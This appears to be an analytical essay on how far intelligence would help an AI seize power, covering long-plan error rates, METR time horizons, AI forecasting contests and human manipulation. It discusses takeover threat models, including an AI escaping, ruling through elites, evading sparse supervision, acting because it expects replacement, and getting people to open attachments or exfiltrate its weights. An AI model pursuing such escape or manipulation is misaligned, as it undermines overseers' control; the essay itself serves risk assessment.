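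How much intelligence adds therefore depends partly on how much information people currently waste. *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a paper that sets out to refute Bostrom's argument, models an AI system as a reasoner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. It concludes that such a system can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting its own program, and that people should worry more about who has access to data. A reply in a discussion of the paper objected that if reasoning were only repeated use of Bayes' theorem, only speed and data would make some people more intelligent than others. Much of the skill in reasoning is finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce.

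The success of AI weather models supports this reply, because they learned from records that people already had but had evidently not fully used. Nobody knows whether records of politics or business contain as much unused information.

Channel capacity is also unlikely to limit a system with an internet connection, which can carry millions of bits per second. But the system may lack the particular information it needs. If a plan depends on whether a certain officer will obey an order, and the officer has told nobody and written nothing down, a faster connection won't help. The system has to find a source closer to the officer, and the search may expose the system.

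### Knowledge spread among many people

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about human institutions in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that central planners can't run an economy well because much of the knowledge they need concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which vessel has empty space this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is about to fail. Such knowledge changes constantly and is hard to put into the statistics that a planning office receives.

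Hayek proposed leaving decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn what they needed to know about everyone else from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. In terms of communication theory, a price compresses a lot of information into one number. But Hayek was writing about planners, not AI, three years before Claude Shannon published that theory, and he did not calculate channel capacity.

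In a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi asked how long a computer with all the necessary data would take to find the best plan for an economy with about 12 million kinds of goods. The methods he considered take time that grows roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of goods. If a plan for 12,000 goods took one second, a plan for 12 million would take about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years. He added that planners would have to agree on what the economy should produce, which is a political problem that no computer can solve for them.

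Shalizi's estimate is about computation rather than noisy channels, and Gwern's reply about complexity applies to it, since a planner may accept a good plan rather than the best one. Hayek's argument is harder to avoid by computing faster, because the planner's data are incomplete. But it applies to running everything from one place. Copies of an AI system could work in many factories and offices, learning local circumstances and following prices as people do. A system seeking power might not need to plan an economy. It could rule through local elites, as the Spaniards did in Mexico, but it would then depend on them.

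Limits on observation and response would also make it harder for people to control AI systems. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a system, each taking one action per minute, and employs a hundred supervisors who can each check one action per minute. They would see one action in ten thousand. Hiring ten times as many supervisors would still leave 99.9 percent of the actions unchecked. The company could do better with a control that works like the strong door in the burglary example. Denying every copy access to the company's bank accounts, for instance, would block a whole class of harmful actions without anyone having to observe them.

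## Errors in long plans

A company's plan to open a factory abroad can fail because someone makes a mistake in carrying it out, such as ordering the wrong machine. It can also fail because it rests on a false belief, such as that local customers want the product, or because of an event that nobody at the company considered, such as a fire at its only supplier.

Skill helps more with some errors than with others. A careful company makes fewer slips, and a well-informed one holds fewer false beliefs. But no company can list everything that might happen, so every company also needs spare money and the freedom to change its plan.

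### How errors compound

Suppose that a plan has n steps, that each step goes wrong with probability e, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the plan. If the errors are independent, so that an error at one step makes errors at other steps neither more nor less likely, the chance of success is

(1 − e)^n.

If each step of a plan has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

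The assumption that errors are independent is reasonable for slips by different people, but one false belief can spoil many steps at once. Suppose that one plan in 100 rests on a false belief that makes every step go wrong, while the other 99 go perfectly. The average error rate per step is still 1 percent, but 99 percent of the plans succeed, instead of the 37 percent that would succeed if errors were independent. However, trying again doesn't help when errors share a cause, because the second attempt rests on the same false belief.

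### Detection and repair

If a planner catches and repairs a share r of its errors in time, the chance of success rises to

(1 − e(1 − r))^n.

Catching nine errors in ten raises the chance of completing the 100-step plan from 37 to 90 percent. Making a tenth as many errors in the first place would work just as well, but it is usually harder. For example, a programmer can run a test in seconds on code that took a day to write. A second, independent check that catches nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise the chance to 99 percent.

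Checking also reveals problems that accurate work can't prevent. The company could build its factory perfectly and still make a product customers don't want, and it will notice this if it looks at its sales every week. But a check only helps if it happens before the damage is done and can find the error. A planner that reviews its own work while holding the same false belief will probably miss the mistake again.

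When failure does little harm, a planner can try again. If a plan has a 37 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A mathematician can discard dozens of failed proofs and keep trying. But a failed coup usually puts the plotters in prison, and people who caught an AI system trying to escape could shut it down or tighten their security.

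Secret plans are especially fragile because repairing a mistake doesn't make witnesses forget it. If each of 100 steps carries an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, it has only a 37 percent chance of staying secret, even if the planner repairs every other kind of error.

### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

Barak and Edelman have another reason to doubt that intelligence brings much advantage in long plans. They distinguish between goals by how soon someone can judge the work. Engineers can test a bridge design before construction, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. In their terms, a short-term AI does only work that people can judge on its own merits, which may include driving cars or trading shares. A long-term AI plans and follows strategies that last for years.

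They accept that AI may far outperform today's people in many fields, but their central claim is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. As with the weather, a sophisticated forecast beats a simple one by a wide margin over short horizons, but its lead shrinks until neither is better than a baseline. They see the same pattern in the Swedish test scores, where doctors did better than chief executives. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of moderate difficulty because effort makes little difference to very easy or impossible ones.

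Barak and Edelman also argue that by the time a dangerous long-term AI exists, people will have short-term AI to help them write secure software, design machines and watch for attacks. The dangerous system would have to overcome people who have this help. They conclude that people would lose control only if, in several key fields, short-term AI were far less useful than long-term AI. They doubt this, partly because engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term components from a long-term system. Checking an answer is also generally easier than finding it, so people could use a system's work without having to trust the system.

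They also expect long tasks to be harder to train for. Many systems learn by trial and error from a reward given at the end of a task. If every step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps, and the system learns little from the rest. AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try another move, but a system learning to run a real company can't reset the company to try a different decision.

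Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, competing against a firm run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain its recommendations in terms of something people can measure, for example by proposing to sell a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the board trusts it to the end. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in an unpredictable world. They therefore expect an AI engineer to have a large advantage over an unaided human engineer, and an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human one.

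A reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that science and engineering need long plans too. One mathematician outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces, long before Grigori Perelman completed it. Good software engineers plan the structure of a program early, while many companies plan only for the next quarter and many politicians only for the next election. Barak and Edelman could answer that other mathematicians could check Perelman's proof once it was finished. But this answer also suggests that an AI system might learn to make long plans by working on long projects whose results people can check.

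Another objection is that a system could pursue a distant goal without an elaborate strategy. It could revise its plan as it went, like the decision-maker in Millner and Heyen's model, and collect money, computers and allies that would be useful whatever happened. This weakens the assumption that a takeover would require foresight far beyond that of humans. But people can also revise their plans, so the system would gain an advantage mainly by noticing changes sooner or reacting to them faster.

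Opponents make mistakes too, and in a contest the difference in error rates matters. Suppose an AI system makes an error in 1 percent of steps and its opponents in 2 percent, and neither side repairs its errors. The system completes a 100-step plan 37 percent of the time and its opponents 13 percent, almost a threefold difference. With 200 steps, the figures are 13 percent and 1.8 percent, more than a sevenfold difference. Reliability can therefore become more valuable as plans get longer, even though better forecasts become less valuable. But most of these plans fail, and when everyone's plans fail, the existing owners of land, money and power stations usually keep them.

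### METR's time horizons

The research organization METR measures how well AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act over many steps, complete tasks of different lengths. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It usually runs each agent six times on each task, and then fits a curve of the form

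P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80 percent. These lengths measure difficulty rather than how long an agent runs, since agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That model's 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours, according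 to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam).

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The January 2026 version of its test had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). When an agent completes most of the hardest tasks, the test gives little evidence of where it would start to fail. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

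The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The people METR times are usually new to the task, so someone familiar with the work might finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that the figures do not measure performance at 95 or 99 percent. He adds that a software engineer may have to oversee a project for months or years. The rapid growth of horizons is evidence that AI systems can handle more than very short work. But METR's tasks have clear goals and a computer can score the results, so even a 16-hour task is short-term work in Barak and Edelman's sense.

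*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated test that METR published in November 2026, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that the models were still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

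### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that the compounding formula might explain METR's results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that the task would take a person. Success then halves each time the task gets longer by the length of the 50 percent horizon, just as a radioactive substance decays:

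P(success) = 0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-day task would succeed a quarter of the time on a two-day task. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time.

The table tests this prediction on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all measured on METR's original set of tasks. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, those for o3 and GPT-5 from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

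| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Predicted 80% horizon (minutes) | Measured 80% horizon (minutes) | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 | 0.09 |

The constant-rate model's prediction of the 80 percent horizon is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more than three times too high for Claude Opus 4.5. Between these two models, the 50 percent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80 percent horizon less than doubled. Claude Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks and succeeded more often on long ones than the constant-rate model predicts. On tasks of about ten hours, twice its 50 percent horizon, the constant-rate model predicts 25 percent success, while METR's curve gives about 40 percent.

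One possible explanation is that the risk of failure falls as an agent works. An agent might fail early because it misunderstands the task, but rarely fail once it has found the right approach. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting a curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ).

The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and a value of 0.37 for people. He took the lower value for people to suggest that they are better at correcting their errors. The result persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-rate model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But a κ of 0.6 would imply an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, still well above the 27 minutes that METR measured. Ord wrote that the discrepancy puzzled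 him.

Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern without any fall in risk. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent success rate on half of all one-hour tasks and a 10 percent success rate on the other half, for an average of 50 percent. If the risk in each task is constant, its success rates on similar two-hour tasks would be 81 and 1 percent, for an average of 41 percent rather than the 25 percent that Ord's formula gives. METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

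Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't tell from a horizon curve which explanation is right. When β is 1 or less, either a mixture of tasks with different constant risks or tasks in which the risk rises can produce exactly the curve that METR fits. The two horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58.

Repeated runs of the same task also give evidence about whether the risk changes as the agent works. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long, so the horizon for two successes should be half the ordinary one. If the risk falls during the task, that horizon should be less than half, and if the risk rises, more than half. Zhao found that it was more than half for all five leading models in METR's older data, which suggests a rising risk. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao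 used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, and not those whose length it had estimated.

Zhao's analysis also assumes that the runs are independent and that a short task is like the beginning of a long one, which METR's data can't confirm. The risk might appear to rise only because tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents. Still, Zhao found no clear evidence in either dataset that the risk falls, so Hamilton's result is weak evidence that agents recover well from their errors.

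Some of the gap may also come from how METR analyses its data. METR (2026) reports that its results are becoming more sensitive to its modelling assumptions as agents complete more of its tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. If Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 20 percent, Ord's formula would still predict an 80 percent horizon of 74 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 27. Closing the gap would take much larger changes. For example, if another analysis cut the 50 percent horizon by a third, to 193 minutes, and doubled the 80 percent horizon, to 54 minutes, the formula would predict 62 minutes.

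Direct observation gives some evidence that agents can recover from errors. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 63 failed runs and found that the newer of two models adapted to its mistakes much better than the older one, which often repeated actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information.

### Longer projects and real work

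In 2026 METR gave agents a longer project with a clear measure of success, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps since May 2024. METR had six AI models start from a record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and other costs.

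GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours and cost $2,500, but this estimate is very uncertain. Agents were cheaper than people only for small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best agents.

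This fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI's advantage shrinks as projects get longer, but not their explanation. Every change in the speedrun can be tested within minutes, so chaos and distant consequences had little to do with the result. The agents seem to have run short of good ideas. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of their ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. Newer models may overcome this limit, which they couldn't do if the limit were on prediction.

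Agents also do worse in everyday work than on METR's tasks. Naam used figures OpenAI and Google published about their own research to estimate 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's test are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the difference is because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

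*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, their use of agents grew at every stage of research between January and August 2026, but they rarely used them for high-level planning. This looks like the firm Barak and Edelman describe, with AI engineers and a human chief executive. But it may only show which decisions people prefer to make themselves, rather than what the agents could do.

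METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes a conflict difficult. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: none of the original tasks involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished a single mistake. An attempt to take power would involve opponents, scarce resources and irreversible mistakes.

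For a plan that allows only one attempt, the horizon at 99 percent success may matter more than the one at 50 percent. Under Ord's constant-rate model, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes. The true figure could be very different, because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well but give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of about 20. A system also might not wait until it was 99 percent sure of success. Cortés and Pizarro took far greater risks, and a system that expected its owners to replace it soon might have little to lose by trying.

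## Forecasting political and social events

Anyone seeking power has to guess what other people will do, such as how an electorate will vote or whether a government will send in troops. Nobody has proved a limit on how accurate such forecasts can be, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people are already close to one. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

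Their reason is that such events have a high irreducible error, which is the error that even the most skilled forecaster would make with the available information. They add that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she considers 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time.

### The Brier score and irreducible error

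The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability that the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If she gives a candidate an 80 percent chance of winning, her score is

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the candidate loses.

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

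Suppose that the best possible forecaster, using all the available information, would give an event a probability of q. Someone who gives it a probability of p has an expected score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the irreducible error. The second is the forecaster's shortfall, which more skill could reduce to zero. Since nobody can observe q, nobody can tell from a score how much of it comes from each term. For example, a forecaster who gives each of 100 events a 20 percent chance will have an average score of 0.16 if 20 of them happen. If each event really had a 20 percent chance, nobody could have done better. But if someone who understood the same information better could have picked out the 20 in advance, the whole 0.16 was shortfall.

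A plateau in human forecasting doesn't show that better prediction is impossible. The best forecasters may have stopped improving because nothing more can be known, or because they all read the same news and miss the same patterns.

### Experts and superforecasters

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by the deep disagreements among respected analysts about the Cold War. Tetlock collected testable predictions from experts and waited to see which came true. The experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this as a sign that such forecasting was impossible. They asked what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

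Tetlock then found people who did much better, at least over shorter periods. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, his Good Judgment Project asked volunteers questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until the following June. The best of them, whom he called superforecasters, had an average Brier score of 0.125 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.185 for the other participants. (The project counted both possible outcomes, which doubles the figures compared with counting only one.) A year later their average was 0.035, though some of that improvement may have come from easier questions.

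The superforecasters also did better than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, although most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. Sources differ on how much further ahead they could see. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), their forecasts 300 days ahead were better than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead, while Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives 60 days instead of 100. These results show that the professionals had not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, even with classified data. They do not refute Kahneman and Klein, who were writing about long-term forecasts.

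Kaj Sotala argues in his 2016 paper that even if prediction has limits, people may not be near them. He divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter recognizes a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do, but in an unfamiliar situation has to imagine how each action would turn out. People develop both abilities through practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get such feedback every day, but intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn whether they were right. Their poor record could therefore reflect a lack of feedback as well as an unpredictable world.

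Superforecasters show how better simulation can improve forecasts. When one of them had to judge whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, he began by asking what would have to happen for the answer to be yes, and what for it to be no. Sotala concludes that AI could become substantially better than people at both simulation and pattern recognition, and might even master fields that are too hard for people.

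AI developers have since found a way around the shortage of feedback. They can give a system only the information that was available before some past event, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and run it again. A human analyst who has learned the outcome can't forget it and try again. However, later information can leak into the test. In one such test, leaks affected 1.65 percent of the system's search results, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. Sotala's argument makes it plausible that there is room for improvement, but doesn't measure how much.

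### Attempts to measure the ceiling

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including their school grades and whether their family had been evicted. The teams received thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year, from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the child's birth. The best models explained only about 20 percent of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

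So many teams using different methods predicted badly that a cleverer analysis of the same data probably wouldn't help much. But this limit on accuracy applies only to those data. The teams had outcomes for only about 2,000 families to learn from, and no information about the six years before the outcomes. Someone who could talk to a family when the child was 14 would probably make better predictions.

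Travis Martin and colleagues (2016) studied how far posts spread on Twitter. Even with extensive data on the users, the content and the success of earlier posts, their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network. Unlike an election, a simulation can be run many times from the same start, which helps researchers estimate the limit on prediction. In the simulation, higher accuracy was possible in theory, but only with perfect knowledge of a very uniform system. Small errors in estimating a post's quality lowered the limit considerably.

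Martin and colleagues made their forecasts before the posts began to spread, but a propagandist can publish a hundred messages, see which ones people share in the first hour and promote those.

In a 2010 study of American football games and film revenues, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, had errors only 3 to 6 percent smaller than those of simple statistical models. The football model used only home advantage and the teams' records. Reeves has suggested that most of the remaining error may be irreducible. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable by evening out the teams. In the football data, markets beat a guess of 50 percent by about 0.04 Brier points. On the forecasting website Metaculus, where many questions concern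 politics, the best human forecasters beat a comparable baseline by 0.13. Politics is evidently more predictable than football, so a limit on forecasting football doesn't apply to politics.

### AI against human forecasters

AI systems were clearly behind the best human forecasters until recently. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they scored better than the human crowd but significantly worse than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, its continuing test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower scores are better). The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

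In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a program that breaks up each question and searches for current information. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. In a column on the subject, Harford gave the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the general public, on a scale where higher is better.

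The human benchmark in this comparison is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters whom the institute last questioned in 2024. The institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

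The AI systems also saw human forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price, which combines the judgments of many traders. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system could therefore score very well on these questions by repeating the price, so a high score is weak evidence of independent judgment.

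Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares ten of the site's professional forecasters, or Pros, with the ten AI systems that did best on a separate set of questions. Both sides answered the same 99 questions in early 2026, and Metaculus then combined the forecasts on each side. The Pros could read and discuss each other's forecasts, while the AI systems could not see any of the Pros' forecasts.

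For a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the team gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the Pros gave it. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column illustrates the average score with an example.

| Season | AI team's average score | 95% confidence interval | AI team's probability where the Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
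| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59% |

In spring 2026 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The Pros still looked stronger as individuals, since nine of the ten finished ahead of every AI system. They also had the better forecast on 64 percent of the questions, but Metaculus notes that the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins.

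This is the closest available test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because the human side was a trained team. But many of the questions were not about geopolitics; one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver. The Pros were also not quite the same as superforecasters, a difference that Good Judgment insists on in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. The company says it has invited the leading AI laboratories to a proper contest and received no response.

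On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Metaculus (2026) describes the Cup as its most popular tournament for people. Hundreds entered, but they competed as individuals and may not have included the world's best forecasters.

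The Cup's rules also favour a tireless competitor. Each tournament lasts four months, and Metaculus averages scores over time, so a forecaster gains by updating quickly whenever the news changes. Metaculus often shows participants the crowd's combined forecast after a while, and it is unclear whether the winning system used it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head competitions.

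De Neufville attributes AI's advantage mainly to the amount of research it can do. He writes that a language model can do a week of his work in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn about the Pope's travels. De Neufville once thought that hard-to-describe human judgment mattered more, but now thinks people often use it as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do.

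### Where this leaves the prediction

At the end of 2026 the prediction still holds, but barely. AI systems now forecast geopolitical events about as well as trained people, and nobody has shown that they clearly outperform a good team. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have responded publicly to the 2026 results. If people are near the limit of how accurately these events can be forecast, AI scores should level off soon, but Alexander gives about a 70 percent chance that they will rise far above the best human scores.

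The Metaculus results suggest that neither side has reached the limit. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would always give the same probability. If two imperfect forecasters are equally accurate but give different probabilities, p₁ and p₂, averaging their forecasts improves the Brier score by (p₁ − p₂)²/4. The confidence interval for spring 2026 implies that the two teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points per question, roughly the difference between forecasting 50 and 60 percent. Averaging forecasts that far apart would improve the Brier score by only 0.0025. This proves that there is a little room for improvement, but there may be much more.

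Future results may be harder to judge because good human forecasters already use AI for research. If the "simple automated tools" that Narayanan and Kapoor allow include an AI forecaster, no improvement in AI could prove their prediction wrong. The same is true of their broader claim about people acting with the help of AI. If AI won only because its probabilities were better calibrated, they could also treat people's worse calibration as one of the minor weaknesses they set aside, although better calibration would still win bets.

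### What better forecasts are worth

A small advantage in forecasting is most valuable in markets, where someone can use it thousands of times. Alexander roughly estimates that if a prediction market gives an event a 50 percent chance and the event is going to happen, the best possible AI's forecast might average between 54 and 62 percent. These averages understate the advantage. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 64 percent half the time and 36 percent the other half would average 54 percent on the events that happen. If it bet one euro at even odds on the likelier side each time, it would win 64 percent of its bets and make an average profit of 28 cents per bet.

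Some AI forecasters seem to be making money. The company FutureSearch gained 6 percent in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, but this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical system would earn. Large bets also move prices against the bettor, and each owner's advantage shrinks as competitors buy similar systems. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds have been the quickest customers, and the British government has used the forecasting company Mantic.

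War offers fewer repetitions. Kahneman and Klein class it with poker as a very uncertain field where the best moves still reliably improve the chance of success, so a better forecaster should have some advantage. But a campaign may need several correct guesses in a row, and then even the better forecaster will often fail unless it can correct its course. Opponents can also hide their intentions, or change their plans when they realize someone has guessed them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

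AI forecasts are also cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Even if AI forecasts were no more accurate, a planner using them could afford to examine a thousand times as many possibilities.

To choose among them, however, it would need to know what each action would cause, and forecasting contests mostly don't test this. A typical question is whether a party will win an election, not what would happen if somebody leaked a document the week before. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) that AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters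 on these conditional questions.

Even a correct forecast may mislead a planner. If voters tend to elect a certain party when the economy is already weakening, its victory will be a good predictor of a recession it did not cause, and preventing the victory would not prevent the recession. Forecasting contests also rarely cover periods as long as a struggle for power might last. A forecaster at Mantic thinks human judgment still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

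Power can also make forecasting easier. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A government that imprisons an opposition leader can predict her movements accurately without skill at forecasting. A program with no police force has to influence people in some other way, such as by paying or persuading them.

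## How far people can be manipulated

A program with no property or authority can get things done only through people and machines that respond to its messages. Changing someone's opinion of a bank is much easier than getting them to rob it, so the table separates four grades of influence.

| Grade of influence | Example | Use in a bid for power |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an opinion | A voter decides that AI companies need less regulation | Weakens opposition, if people act on the opinion |
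| Getting a cheap action | An employee opens an attachment | May give access to a computer or a building |
| Getting a costly action against the person's interest | An engineer risks prison to copy an AI system out of her company | Gets past people who know the danger |
| Keeping many people obedient over time | Soldiers and officials follow a new ruler's orders for years | Holds power after the first success |

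An AI might need someone to take only one easy action to help it escape, but it could rule a country only if soldiers, officials and power-station workers kept obeying it, or if machines could do their jobs.

Deception can hide the harm an action may do to the person who takes it, so a manipulator doesn't have to find someone willing to accept that harm. For example, an employee who opens a malicious email attachment may lose her job, even though she thought opening it was safe.

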